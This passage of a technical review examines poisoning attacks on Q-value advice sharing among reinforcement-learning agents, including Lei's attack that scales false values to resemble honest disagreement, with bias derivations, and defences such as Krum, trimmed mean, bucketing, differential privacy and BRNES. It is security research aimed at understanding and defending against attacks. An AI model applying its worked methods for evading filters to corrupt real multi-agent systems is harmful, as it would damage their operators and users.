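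Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, trace part of the remaining error to the filtering of extreme values. If agent A discards B's value while B keeps A's, information flows only one way, and the group's values no longer settle on the true average. To avoid this, their method has each agent relay the values it received. A value then reaches an agent two links away by several routes, and the receiver uses it only if at least 3F + 1 copies agree. With one corrupted link per round (F = 1), that means four matching copies. In a network with enough such routes, every agent's state values converge to the optimal ones.

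This is a strong result against an attacker who alters messages on a few links. It doesn't cover a dishonest agent, because Lee and Panagou assume that all agents follow the protocol. An agent that sends the same false number to every neighbour would produce plenty of matching copies.

### Averaging it inside the learning target

The advice-sharing scheme in Lei's thesis leaves the advisee's entries alone and changes what they move towards. The agent acts, receives its reward and reaches the next state s′. It then asks the others for their Q-values for all actions in s′, averages them with its own, and uses the highest average in its target:

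target = r + γ max over a′ of (1/n) Σ Q_j(s′, a′)

Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over its estimates, which tends to select whichever one happens to be too high. Averaging helps honest agents because it cancels some of these errors before the agent takes the maximum.

A single false message has little effect with Lei's settings of four agents, a discount factor of 0.85 and a learning rate of 0.2. An attacker who sends values 1 too high moves the target by 0.85 / 4, or about 0.21, and the entry by 0.2 × 0.21, or about 0.04. Lei doesn't calculate where the values end up if the attacker keeps doing this. The derivation below covers a simplified case.

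Suppose that one of n agents adds an offset d to every Q-value it sends, and let b be the amount by which everyone's own Q-values are too high once learning has settled. The honest agents send values that are too high by b, and the attacker sends values that are too high by b + d. The average is then too high by b + d/n. The update multiplies this by γ and adds a correct reward, so the values stop moving when

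b = γ (b + d/n), which gives b = γ d / [ n (1 − γ) ]

For γ = 0.85 and n = 4, each unit of offset becomes a lasting bias of about 1.42. That is almost seven times the effect on a single target, because every agent's inflated values feed into all the agents' next targets. If the attacker stops, the bias shrinks by 15% each time the agents update all their entries, so it halves in about four rounds.

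The derivation assumes that all agents have the same task and rewards, keep their values in tables, update every entry repeatedly, and consult all the others at every update. It also assumes episodes never end. Lei's agents use neural networks, where changing one value also changes others, so the formula is only a guide for them.

The result also depends on how the attacker forms its messages. The formula assumes that the attacker adds d to its own current estimate and trains on the same average as everyone else, false values included. If it leaves its own offset out when it trains, the honest agents' bias is 1.12 per unit of d instead of 1.42. If it always sends the correct value plus d, the bias is γ d / [ n − γ (n − 1) ], or 0.59 per unit of d. More than half of the bias in the main case therefore comes from the attacker's own estimates, which rise along with everyone else's and so raise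 the values it sends.

### Why a constant offset matters when episodes end

Adding the same bias to every Q-value doesn't change which action an agent chooses. If two actions are worth 3 and 5, adding 1.42 to both leaves the second ahead by 2.

This changes if episodes can end. A final state has no next-state estimate, so the target for the last step is just the reward, and false advice can't raise it. The attacker in effect adds a bonus of γ d / n to the reward for every step that does not end the episode. If the bonus is large enough, the learner will value continuing the episode more than finishing it.

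Lei's routing task shows how large it has to be. An agent gets 20 for reaching its destination and −0.1 for an ordinary move. Next to the destination, finishing is worth 20, while wandering for ever seems to be worth (γ d / n − 0.1) / (1 − γ). Wandering looks better once

d > n [ 20 (1 − γ) + 0.1 ] / γ

With four agents, the discount factor makes a large difference:

| Discount factor | Bias per unit of offset, without final states | Offset at which wandering looks better |
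|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.42 | 14.6 |
| 0.90 | 2.25 | 9.3 |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 24.75 | 1.2 |

At a discount factor of 0.85, the attacker has to inflate the values it sends by almost three quarters of the largest reward in the task, which a receiver could easily notice. At 0.99, an offset of 1.2 is enough. An agent that values distant rewards highly loses little by postponing the reward of 20, so a small bonus for each further step can outweigh that loss.

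A negative offset penalizes every further step. In the routing task, this only makes finishing more attractive. It would be harmful in a task where an agent can end the episode early with a bad outcome, such as the StarCraft battle.

An attacker who inflates only one action's value doesn't need to exploit the end of an episode. In cell 2 of the column, the value of moving up is 0.17 lower than that of moving down. If advice overwrites the learner's entry, adding any offset above 0.17 to the value of moving up changes the learner's choice at once. With blending at β = 0.1, the offset must be above 1.7 for a single message to change the choice.

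When advice enters through the update target, the attacker has to manipulate the values of the state the advisee would reach next. Its advised values for cell 1 don't change the advisee's Q-values for actions in cell 1, but they do change its Q-values for moving there. With four agents, an offset above 0.76 on the best action in cell 1 makes moving up from cell 2 look better than moving down, so the advisee chooses to move away from the goal.

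### Does it help that the advisee picks its own action?

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that Q-value advice is more flexible than action advice, because the advisee can use the Q-value to update its policy and then choose its own action. Q-value advice therefore also seems safer, since false advice would still have to sway the advisee's own judgement.

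In PSAF that judgement offers little protection. The advisee takes the action with the highest Q-value, so an adviser can determine the action by sending a high enough value, just as it could by recommending the action. The false value also stays in the advisee's Q-table. A false recommendation to go up from cell 2 causes one detour, whereas the false value of 5 causes 109 detours at a learning rate of 0.1.

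*Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) criticises action advice because the advisee follows it once and then forgets it. Forgetting is useful, however, when the adviser is dishonest. One of the paper's remedies keeps some of this protection: the advisee repeats an advised action only as long as doing so raises its own Q-value by more than a set threshold. When advice overwrites the learner's Q-value directly, the learner applies no such test.

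They also point out that sharing Q-values requires agents with identical optimal policies and learning structures, or a hand-made translation between them. An honest peer whose rewards are twice as large as the advisee's would send Q-values twice as high, and the advisee could not tell this from an attack. The larger rewards would not change which action the peer recommends.

The method that Ye and colleagues propose fits their argument better than PSAF does. Their advisee uses the Q-values it receives only to shift the probabilities with which it picks its next action, and it updates its own Q-table from its own rewards and estimates. A false Q-value can still lead it to choose a worse action, but the false value never enters its table, and the table's values later shift the probabilities back. Action advice offers the same protection because it also keeps advice out of the learned values.

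Q-values have two security advantages over actions as advice. First, small lies can be harmless. If an adviser overstates the value of moving up from cell 2 by 0.1, the advisee still goes down, whereas it carries out any wrong action that it agrees to follow. Second, an advisee can check whether a value is possible. No policy in the column can earn more than 1, so an advisee that knows this can cut the false 5 to 1, and it then goes up 5 times instead of 109.

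In the routing task, the same check removes the incentive to wander. If the agent treats every value above 20 as 20, the estimated value of carrying on is at most −0.1 + 0.85 × 20 = 16.9, which is less than the 20 for finishing. The limit is much looser where rewards recur. In Lei's cleaning task, an agent earns 10 for each pile of rubbish, so an advisee with only this information could reject only values above 10 / (1 − 0.85), or about 67. An attacker can distort values considerably without exceeding such a limit, and the one in Lei's thesis stays even closer to the honest values by matching its offset to the normal disagreement between agents.

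## Poisoned Q-values that resemble honest disagreement

Honest agents still disagree about what an action is worth, because they start with different random weights and gather different experience. Lei designed an attack in which a malicious agent works out how far apart its peers' Q-values usually are, then falsifies the Q-values it shares by about that much so that they look like honest disagreement. The attack is the subject of one chapter of a 2024 thesis at the University of Technology Sydney, which lists it as a paper under review at *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*.

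### Measuring the spread and shifting by it

The malicious agent learns the task alongside the others and asks for advice as they do. Whenever it reaches a new state of its own, its peers send it their honest Q-values for that state. It adds its own estimate and computes the mean Q̄ and the spread

σ = √[ (1/n) Σ (Q_j − Q̄)² ]

where n is the number of agents. When an honest agent later asks about a state s, the malicious agent looks up its own estimate for s and sends

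Q_m(s, a) + βσ, with −2 ≤ β ≤ 2

Suppose four agents estimate an action's value in the malicious agent's state as 4, 4, 6 and 6, so the mean is 5 and σ is 1. An honest agent then asks about another state, where the malicious agent's own estimate is 8. With β = 2, the malicious agent sends 10. If the three honest agents' estimates are 7, 8 and 9, the average of all four is 8.5 instead of 8. This change is small, but by the bias formula for averaged targets, a constant offset of 2 would eventually raise every Q-value by about 2.8 at Lei's discount factor of 0.85.

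The thesis calls σ the variance, but the formula takes a square root and so gives the standard deviation. Anyone who rebuilt the attack using the variance would get a different shift. For example, if the standard deviation is 3, the variance is 9, and a shift of twice the variance is six standard deviations, far outside the range meant to hide the poisoned Q-values.

Even with the right formula, the attacker is partly guessing. It measures the spread in one state and applies it in another, where the honest agents may agree much more closely. It also centres its false Q-values on its own estimate, because it doesn't know what the others will answer.

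The formula doesn't show whether the attacker computes a separate σ for each action. If one σ covers all actions, the attacker raises all the values in a state equally. This matters mainly because episodes end, so a large enough offset can make wandering look better than finishing. In the routing task, the offset would have to exceed 14.6, which requires a standard deviation above 7.3 in the agents' estimates when the largest reward is only 20. With a separate σ for each action and a positive β, the attack adds most to the values of the actions that the agents disagree about most, which could change an advisee's choice with much smaller offsets.

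The attack may also weaken itself. If the agents keep tables and update every entry repeatedly, they all move towards targets that contain nearly the same average. Their estimates then converge, so σ shrinks, and the attacker's shift shrinks with it. The damage therefore lasts only if the agents keep disagreeing. Neural networks that learn from different experience can do so, but Lei doesn't report how σ changed during training.

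In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) had already used the same idea against distributed machine learning, where the participating computers are called workers. Their attacker controls several workers, estimates the mean and standard deviation of each parameter from those workers' data alone, and shifts every parameter by a fixed number of standard deviations. Corrupting a fifth of the workers in this way cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50%. Lei's attacker can work alone because the honest agents send it the numbers it needs.

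### What 95% resemblance means

Lei argues that the poisoned advice resembles honest advice with a probability of 95%. The figure comes from the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations (2σ) of the mean. It measures how often honest advice would fall inside the attacker's range, not how likely a receiver is to miss the attacker. Poisoned values at the edge of the range resemble honest advice poorly, since only about 2% of honest values would be at least as high as the mean plus 2σ.

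The argument that Q-values follow a normal distribution has a larger gap. Lei relies on the central limit theorem for Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. If such a chain settles into a stable long-run pattern, the average of some quantity over many steps is approximately normal. The theorem could describe the average Q-value that one agent sees along a long path, but it doesn't cover how several agents' estimates vary for the same action in the same state, which is what the attack depends on. The theorem also assumes a fixed chain and a fixed function, whereas learning agents keep changing their policies and Q-values.

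The attacker can shift its advice by two standard deviations under any distribution, so the attack does not require normality. Without normality, however, the share of values guaranteed to lie within two standard deviations falls from 95% to 75%.

In a group of four, however, a two-standard-deviation test cannot reject any message if the receiver computes the mean and standard deviation from those same four messages with Lei's formula. No message can then be more than about 1.73 standard deviations from the mean. The receiver would accept a value of one million even if the other three were 0. The attacker's 10 in the example above is only 1.3 standard deviations from the mean.

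A receiver could detect poisoning better by recording the values each peer sends. If honest errors were random and independent, an honest peer would almost never send ten values in a row that were all two standard deviations too high. But separately initialised agents can have lasting biases, so a consistent deviation doesn't prove malice.

Baruch and colleagues calculate how far attackers can shift their values, rather than fixing the limit at two standard deviations. The limit is the largest shift that still leaves enough honest values further out for a false value to become the median. It is 1.75 standard deviations with 24 attackers among 50 workers, about 1.28 with five among ten, and zero with one among four. A single agent in Lei's setting therefore can't expect to make its value the median by shifting it, though it can still pull an ordinary average.

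### How much the malicious message counts

The thesis prints the advisee's target three times in this form:

r + γ max over a of [ (1/n) Σ Q_j(s′, a) + Q_m(s′, a) ]

where the sum runs from 1 to n. Read literally, the malicious agent's value Q_m is not divided by n, so it counts in full on top of the average. If every agent estimated the next state at 10, the expression in brackets would be 20, and 17 after discounting. The Q-values would keep growing even if the malicious agent told the truth.

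Lei probably didn't run the experiments with the formula as printed. The text describes the step as a simple mean, and the attack weakened as the group grew, which fits a weight of 1/n but not a full weight. The printed formula is most likely missing a pair of brackets around the two terms. If the code did match it, the experiments would mostly have measured the damage from a faulty average.

### Slower learning in three tasks

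Two of the tasks take place on grids, each in a small and a large version, with four agents. In the cleaning task, the agents collect 80 piles of rubbish among 45 obstacles, in a layout that changes every episode. In the routing task, each agent looks for the best route to a destination. Besides the rewards already described, agents receive a penalty for hitting an obstacle, which is 2 in cleaning and 1 in routing. The third task uses SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator. Agents control traffic lights at four or six intersections to get 48 flows of vehicles through quickly.

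For comparison, Lei also tried adding random noise to the states and reversing the sign of the rewards. The table shows the extra steps in the grid tasks and the loss of reward in SUMO, relative to training with no attack and no defence.

| Task | Flipped rewards | Random states | Poisoned advice | Poisoned advice, trimmed mean | Poisoned advice, Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, small | 27.41% | 24.73% | 57.40% | 197.75% | 154.33% |
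| Cleaning, large | 13.27% | 27.19% | 58.76% | 52.86% | 108.92% |
| Routing, small | 109.18% | 29.38% | 148.59% | 88.43% | 142.78% |
| Routing, large | 38.05% | 3.86% | 91.16% | 86.80% | 73.50% |
| SUMO, small | 5.47% | 10.48% | 22.19% | 18.53% | 17.72% |
| SUMO, large | 9.20% | 1.90% | 24.12% | 10.29% | 8.01% |

Without a defence, poisoned advice did the most damage of the three attacks in all six settings. In routing, agents that received poisoned advice were still taking longer routes at the end of training, when the other two attacks had little effect. This is decent evidence that one dishonest adviser in a group of four can slow the others down considerably.

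This is weaker evidence that poisoned advice is a stronger attack than the other two. Lei doesn't give the size of the random noise, and more noise would presumably have done more harm. The percentages also seem to come from different stages of training, since the text links the comparison attacks' figures in small routing to the beginning and the figures for large cleaning to a later, stable stage.

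The chapter gives neither the value of β nor the number of runs. For a different method in the same thesis, Lei reports more than 20 runs per task, with standard deviations. Without the same information for this method, a reader can't tell whether a gap of a few percentage points is more than chance. Without β, a reader also can't tell whether the attacker inflated or deflated the values, and the two harm learners differently.

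### Larger groups and more attackers

Lei repeated the cleaning task with five different group sizes and one malicious agent in each. The attack weakened as the group grew, most clearly in groups of more than four. In a group of ten, one malicious agent increased the number of steps by about 11%, and five increased it by more than 60%.

The second result roughly matches the bias formula, since five attackers that add the same offset produce five times the bias of one. In the first result, the damage falls faster than the formula suggests. Going from four agents to ten cuts a single attacker's weight by a factor of 2.5, but the damage dropped by a factor of about five, from 57% or 59% to 11%. Bias in the Q-values doesn't translate directly into extra steps, though, because a small bias may leave the agent's preferred action unchanged in most states.

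A larger group is therefore a partial defence, as long as the number of attackers stays the same. It also gives filters such as Krum more honest inputs to compare. But when five of ten agents are attackers, honest agents no longer outnumber malicious ones, and no aggregation rule can guarantee a bounded error.

### Krum and trimmed mean under attack

Lei then replaced the plain average with Krum, which selects the message closest to its neighbours, or with the trimmed mean, which drops the extremes. Lei concludes that the attack worked better against agents with these defences than against undefended agents.

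The table only partly supports that. Three of the twelve results with a defence are worse than the matching result without one (both rules in small cleaning, and Krum in large cleaning). The other nine are better, some only slightly. In large SUMO, Krum reduced the loss of reward from 24.12% to 8.01%, and the trimmed mean reduced it to 10.29%.

The three bad results are hard to interpret because Lei reports no runs with a defence and no attack. Suppose clean training without a defence takes 200 steps. An increase of 154.33% under Krum would bring that to about 509. The attack would account for the whole increase if Krum alone added no steps, but it would add only 13% if Krum alone had already raised the number to 450. We can't tell from the published figures which is closer to the truth, so they don't show that Krum made the attack more effective.

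The nine better results depend less on the missing runs. The table compares attacked agents with and without the defence, which is enough for someone who knows that an attack is under way. Deciding whether to leave a defence on permanently also requires knowing how much it reduces performance when nobody attacks.

The trimmed mean's figures for cleaning raise a further doubt. The small and large grids have the same rewards and numbers of obstacles and piles, and without a defence the attack did almost equal damage in both. With the trimmed mean, the increase was 197.75% in one and 52.86% in the other. A gap that large could come from chance differences between runs, or from training that had become unstable.

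The grid tasks also had too few agents for Krum, with only four. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues needs at least 2f + 3 messages for f attackers, which is five for one attacker. With four messages, Krum scores each one by its single nearest neighbour, so the two closest messages always tie for the lowest score. Blanchard and colleagues break the tie by choosing the agent with the smaller identifier. If the closest pair is the attacker's value and an honest one, an arbitrary numbering can therefore decide whether the receiver adopts the attacker's value. The thesis describes Krum with n − f neighbours instead of n − f − 2, where n is the number of messages, and it isn't clear which version the experiments used.

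The large SUMO setting has six intersections. If each had its own agent, it is the only setting with enough messages for Krum's guarantee. Krum also removed the largest share of the damage there, though a single result like this may be a coincidence. The later proof by Bareilles and colleagues would cover four agents with one attacker, but it applies to MultiKrum, and Lei tested the original Krum rule.

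The trimmed mean had enough messages, since it needs only an honest majority, but it doesn't change the average in the earlier example. From 7, 8, 9 and 10, it removes the honest 7 and the false 10, and the remaining two average 8.5, the same as the plain mean. Trimming would help if the attacker sent 100, because the result would stay at 8.5 while the plain mean rose to 31, but Lei's attacker avoids lies that large. The thesis doesn't report how often Krum chose the malicious message or how often the trimmed mean removed it, which would have tested the disguise directly.

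### Honest disagreement and the cost of filtering

Lei suggests that the defences sometimes cancelled good advice from honest agents. Filters can do this even when nobody is attacking. Suppose four honest agents are learning the routing task and only one has found the destination. Their Q-values for the final move are 0, 0, 0 and 20. The plain mean is 5, so the advisee can still learn that the move is valuable. The trimmed mean and Krum both return 0 because the only informed answer looks like an outlier.

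This can't fully explain the thesis results. It should do the most harm in routing, where rewards are rare, but the filters reduced the damage there and increased it mainly in cleaning. Krum has another drawback in both tasks because it uses one agent's values, so honest agents' errors no longer cancel out as they do in an average.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, ran the kind of test that is missing from the thesis. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 20 workers, all of them honest. When all the workers had similar data, the filters cost little. The researchers then gave the workers different data, with some digits much rarer than others:

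| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Median of each coordinate | 97.72% | 80.36% |

The classifiers trained with these filters had learned the two or three most common digits and largely ignored the rest, because no single message represents the group when honest messages differ for good reasons. For example, if eleven workers send −1 and ten send +1, the mean is about −0.05, but both Krum and the median return −1. The workers were sending corrections to a classifier, not Q-values, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over to Lei's tasks. But separately initialised agents with different experience differ in a similar way, so a large loss from filtering alone is plausible.

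An attacker can exploit this without falsifying any numbers. In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, all the malicious workers copy one honest worker, which gives that worker too much weight. When five of the 25 workers were attackers and the workers held different data, accuracy fell to 37.33% under Krum and 64.27% under the median, compared with 92.73% under plain averaging. No filter that uses only the messages can tell a copy from the original. Lei's attacker imitates the spread of honest messages, so it should be somewhat easier to catch than one that repeats an honest message exactly.

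Better rules can reduce the problem but not remove it. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable squared error is proportional to δρ², where δ is the malicious fraction and ρ measures how far apart honest messages typically are. Doubling the disagreement between honest agents therefore quadruples the unavoidable squared error. Lei's attacker also scales its false messages by this disagreement.

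Their remedy, bucketing, puts the messages into random groups, averages each group and then filters the averages. The averages usually differ less than the original messages, but one attacker contaminates its whole bucket. With one attacker, ten messages in buckets of two give five averages, at most one of them false, which is just enough for Krum. Four messages give only two averages, one of them false, so bucketing can't help a group as small as Lei's. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that even in larger groups an unlucky draw may not reduce the disagreement at all, for example if it sorts 0, 0, 2 and 2 into one bucket of zeros and one of twos. It proposes averaging each message with its nearest neighbours instead, which gave consistently smaller errors than bucketing in its experiments.

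Centred clipping may suit a small group better. The receiver starts from a guess, limits how far each message can pull it away, and adds the average of the limited pulls to the guess. In tests by Karimireddy and colleagues where participants held different data, it reached 98.78% accuracy without an attack and 91.53% under the mimic attack. Lei didn't try it, but an advisee could use its own Q-value as the guess and count that value in the average. If its value is 8, the messages are 7, 9 and the false 10, and the limit is 1, the result is 8.25 instead of 8.5, which halves the attacker's effect without discarding an honest message.

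## Choosing advisers at random and adding privacy noise

Filters such as Krum try to pick out false messages, which is hard when honest advisers disagree. An advisee can instead limit the influence of any single adviser, honest or not. Several researchers have done this with differential privacy, a technique originally developed to protect personal data.

### What differential privacy guarantees

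Suppose a server publishes how many of 100 robots hit an obstacle today. Someone who already knows which of the other 99 did can work out whether the last one did too. The server can prevent this by adding a random number to the count.

In the standard definition, which Ye and colleagues also use, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs Ω,

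Pr[M(D) ∈ Ω] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ Ω]

ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means the output reveals less about any one record. The noise usually comes from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is Δ/ε. The sensitivity Δ is the most that one record can change the answer. One robot changes the count by at most 1, so the published count is off by 1 on average when ε = 1 and by 10 when ε = 0.1.

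The server in this example sees the true data. Local differential privacy needs no trusted server, because each participant randomises its own data before sending them. Suppose each robot reports whether it hit an obstacle, with ε = 1. It sends the true answer with probability e / (e + 1), or 73%, and otherwise sends the opposite. A single answer then reveals little about that robot, but the receiver can still estimate the total. If 40% of a large group hit an obstacle, about 45% will report a hit, and the receiver can estimate the true share from that figure.

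Privacy budgets add up, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues explain in *More Than Privacy* (2020), a survey of uses of differential privacy in AI. Twenty answers with ε = 1 each give a combined guarantee of ε = 20, which is much weaker. Someone who asks the same robot 20 times, and gets fresh noise each time, can take the majority answer as the likely true one.

### A random choice of adviser

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, and that record can be an adviser's past performance instead of a person's data. *Differentially Private Malicious Agent Avoidance in Multiagent Advising Learning* (Ye, Zhu, Zhou and Yu, 2020) builds a defence on this. The advisee treats the choice of adviser as a bandit problem. It adds Laplace noise to the rewards associated with each adviser, then uses the noisy rewards to pick one, so the choice is partly random and one malicious adviser can't change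 it much.

*More Than Privacy*, which comes from the same group, describes the choice with a slightly different tool, the exponential mechanism. The advisee picks adviser j with a probability proportional to

exp(ε q_j / 2Δ)

where q_j is the adviser's score and Δ is the most that one record can change a score. Derstroff and colleagues' rule for choosing peers has the same form, with a temperature of 2Δ/ε.

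Suppose there are ten advisers with scores between 0 and 1, and ε = 1. If the malicious adviser scores 1 and the other nine score 0, the advisee picks the malicious one about 15% of the time. If the malicious adviser scores 0 and the others score 1, the advisee picks it about 6% of the time. An advisee that always took the highest score would pick the malicious adviser every time in the first case and never in the second. Random choice is therefore good protection against an adviser with a faked record, which matters if advisers report their own reward histories, as the wording in *More Than Privacy* suggests. However, the advisee would also pick an honest expert in the same position only about 15% of the time.

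The guarantee covers the choice of adviser, not the content of the advice. An advisee that picks the malicious adviser can receive a Q-value of 5 when the true value is 1, and the damage depends on how the update uses that value. The guarantee also weakens with every choice. To keep a total of ε = 1 over 100 requests, an advisee can use only ε = 0.01 for each, and it then picks the perfect adviser barely more often than any other. The group's method stops communication when the privacy budget runs out, which the group considers an advantage because it saves messages.

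According to the abstract, the method reduces the impact of malicious agents "without identifying them". *More Than Privacy* lists this as the method's drawback, which seems the better description, since an unidentified malicious adviser stays in the group. The researchers tested the method on packet routing, according to Lei and colleagues' survey, *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). When malicious agents were present, agents using the method collected more reward, learned faster and sent fewer messages than agents that broadcast their requests to all neighbours.

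### Noisy advice from similar states

Differential advising, a later method by Ye and colleagues, uses the same mathematics for a different purpose. Most advising schemes let an adviser answer only if it has information about the advisee's exact state. In a search-and-rescue task, where a robot's state lists the contents of the eight cells around it, exact matches may be rare. Differential advising therefore lets advisers use information about a neighbouring state, which differs in only one cell.

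The advisee adds Laplace noise to such advice before using it. Ye and colleagues estimate the sensitivity from the rewards. A cell could hold either a victim, worth 10, or an obstacle, worth −5, so they multiply the difference of 15 by the learning rate of 0.2 to get a sensitivity of 3. With ε = 1, the noise therefore has an average size of 3, in a task where the largest reward is 10.

In this task, agents needed 15% to 20% fewer steps than with an AdhocTD-style method and 40% fewer than without advice. Ye and colleagues didn't test advice from similar states without noise, so the noise may have contributed nothing to this reduction. Their proof that the noise very probably raises the agent's average reward can't be right, because the noise is symmetric around zero and lowers that average as often as it raises it. The reduction more likely comes from having more advice to use.

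Ye and colleagues didn't design the method to resist attacks. If several advisers answer, the advisee takes the advice from the most similar state, and it adds no noise if the states are identical. A dishonest adviser therefore only has to claim an exact match to have its values used unaltered. An advisee with a similar state in its own memory uses that instead of asking anyone, which happens to reduce the risk.

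### BRNES

Hossain, La and colleagues (2023) argue in *BRNES* that privacy noise alone is a poor defence against false advice because a strategic attacker can exploit it. Their framework, Byzantine Robust Neighbor Experience Sharing, counters false advice with two other measures and uses noise only to protect the advisers' privacy.

In the task used by Hossain and colleagues, robots on a grid look for a goal worth 10 and receive small penalties for hitting walls and moving obstacles. An attacker shuffles its Q-values among the four actions and adds noise about as large as the maximum reward. For example, Q-values of 2, 8, 4 and 1 for left, right, up and down might become 8, 1, 2 and 4 before the noise is added. The researchers chose this attack because it is simple. If the attacker reshuffles for every request, each action receives each value equally often, so the errors partly cancel over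 time. An attacker that always swapped the values of the best and worst actions would be more dangerous, but the experiments don't include one.

The first measure is a neighbour zone. The advisee asks only agents within a distance of

r = √(H × W / N)

where H and W are the grid's height and width and N is the number of agents. On a 10-by-10 grid with ten agents, r is about 3.2. If the agents are spread at random, an advisee in the middle of the grid has four or five others in its zone, and an advisee in a corner has one or two. The zone moves with the advisee, and all agents start each episode in random places, so the same attacker shouldn't keep advising the same victim.

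However, the zone doesn't lower the share of attackers among the advisers. It also depends on positions, which the attackers partly control, so an attacker could follow its victim or wait beside the goal, where every agent has to go.

The second measure is to blend the Q-values the advisee receives with its own. For each action, the average of the received values gets a weight of 0.15 and the advisee's own value gets 0.85. The advisee then picks an action and makes an ordinary Q-learning update with a learning rate of 0.1.

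### How much protection blending gives

A weight of 0.85 on the advisee's own value protects it well against a single false message. If the advisee holds the true value of 8 and receives a false value of 0, its entry falls only to 6.8.

As with QD-learning, repeated false advice does much more damage. Suppose every adviser in the zone sends the same false value F before each update, and the learning target stays at the true value T. One round turns the entry Q into

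0.9 × (0.85 Q + 0.15 F) + 0.1 T

The entry settles at about 0.57 F + 0.43 T, which is 57% of the way from T to the false value F. With T = 8 and F = 0, it settles at about 3.4. The advisee picks its action after blending and before the update, when the entry is 64% of the way from T to F.

Honest neighbours give limited help because they receive false advice too. If 40% of every agent's advisers are malicious, and the attack has distorted the values from the rest equally, the entries settle 35% of the way to F.

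These figures apply to an action that the advisee takes every time. Blending changes the values of all four actions, but the update corrects only the value of the action taken. Ten rounds of advice from malicious neighbours move the other values 80% of the way to the false ones. Because the agents explore on only 8% of their steps, the advisee can avoid a good action with a falsely low value for a long time.

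Asking for advice less often reduces the damage. If false advice arrives before every tenth update, the entry for an action the advisee keeps taking moves between 7% and 21% of the way to F.

It is unclear how often agents in BRNES ask for advice. The advisee computes a number that falls as it visits a state more often and as it uses up its advice budget. In the text, this number is the probability of asking, which is at most 10% with the published settings and gives decent protection. In the printed algorithm, the advisee instead asks whenever the number is between 0 and 0.1. That happens on every visit to a state after roughly the first hundred, so the protection is weak.

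### Scrambled Q-values

To protect its privacy, an honest adviser in BRNES also randomises what it sends. For each of the four actions, it keeps the true Q-value with probability

e^(ε/4) / (3 + e^(ε/4))

and otherwise sends the Q-value of one of the other three actions. The privacy budget is divided by four because each answer contains four values.

With ε = 1, the setting in the main experiments, the adviser sends the right value for an action only 30% of the time, compared with 25% if it picked one of the four values at random. The noise shrinks the differences between actions to about 7% of their true size on average, so a gap of 6 between the best action and the next becomes 0.4. Honest advice in BRNES therefore looks much like the attackers' shuffled advice, apart from the extra noise that attackers add.

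The table shows the average time, in seconds on a laptop, that the agents spent learning before they reached the goal.

| Grid | Malicious agents | AdhocTD | Differential advising | BRNES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 5 agents | 0% | 91.3 | 699.7 | 552.4 |
| | 20% | 3,125.1 | 776.5 | 584.9 |
| | 40% | 4,170.2 | 970.1 | 754.2 |
| 10 × 10, 10 agents | 0% | 750.2 | 1,032.7 | 1,188.9 |
| | 30% | 14,845.5 | 2,470.1 | 1,598.2 |
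| | 40% | 15,640.1 | 2,660.2 | 1,877.8 |
| 30 × 30, 20 agents | 0% | 45,487.5 | 71,479.4 | 61,693.8 |
| | 30% | 164,852.8 | 95,172.9 | 73,740.8 |
| | 40% | 245,425.7 | 146,295.7 | 103,787.3 |

With 40% attackers, BRNES was 8.32 times faster than AdhocTD on the medium grid, the figure given in the paper's abstract. It was 5.5 times faster on the small grid and about 2.4 times faster on the large one. Compared with differential advising, BRNES was 1.3 to 1.4 times faster on all three grids.

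Without attackers, BRNES was slower than AdhocTD on all three grids. It took six times as long on the small grid, 58% longer on the medium one and 36% longer on the large one. Whether BRNES is still the better choice depends on how likely an attack is. On the medium grid, it has the lower expected time if the chance that 40% of the agents are attackers is above about 3%. On the other two grids, the threshold is between 10% and 12%.

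AdhocTD's collapse is striking because the environment can still correct an agent that follows false advice about actions. Two features of the test probably made things worse. Each agent could ask for advice up to 100,000 times, so the limit offered little protection. An episode ended only when all agents had reached the goal or time ran out, so one misled agent could hold up the rest.

Hossain and colleagues didn't test agents that learn alone, which is the main gap in the evidence. BRNES agents give advice little weight, and the advice is close to random even when it is honest. They may have withstood the attack mostly by learning almost nothing from one another, in which case agents without advice would have done as well. The researchers also didn't test the zone, the blending and the noise separately, so the table can't show which helped.

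### An advisee that reads its adviser's Q-table

BRNES adds noise because advice can also leak information. A dishonest advisee can copy the adviser's whole Q-table by asking about each state in turn. On a 10-by-10 grid where the state is only the robot's position, that takes 100 answers with four Q-values each. The table shows what the adviser would do in every state, so the advisee can use it to infer the adviser's route and what the adviser is rewarded for.

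Hossain and colleagues measured how well an attacker could infer an adviser's movements through repeated requests. Without noise, the attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time within 3,000 episodes. The success rate fell as they lowered ε to 0.1, the strongest privacy setting in that test.

The formal guarantee in BRNES is weaker than the paper claims. An adviser only moves its true Q-values from one action to another, so every number it sends is a real entry from its table. Local differential privacy requires that any message could have come from any adviser, but an adviser with different Q-values could never have sent the same numbers. The advisee can learn a lot from them. If the discount factor is 0.8 and the goal is worth 10, an advisee that receives a highest value of 6.4 can infer that the goal is three steps away.

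Repeated requests also weaken the scrambling. The true value for an action appears in 30% of answers, and each of the other three values in 23%. If the adviser's Q-values stay the same and it uses fresh noise each time, about 500 answers are usually enough to tell which value belongs to which action. Limiting requests per advisee would help, as would sending the same scrambled answer to repeated questions.

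According to Lei and colleagues, Prakash and colleagues tried to reconstruct an agent's reward function from a policy that differential privacy was supposed to protect, and their error didn't depend on ε. Hiding the details of a policy may therefore do little to hide the goals behind it.

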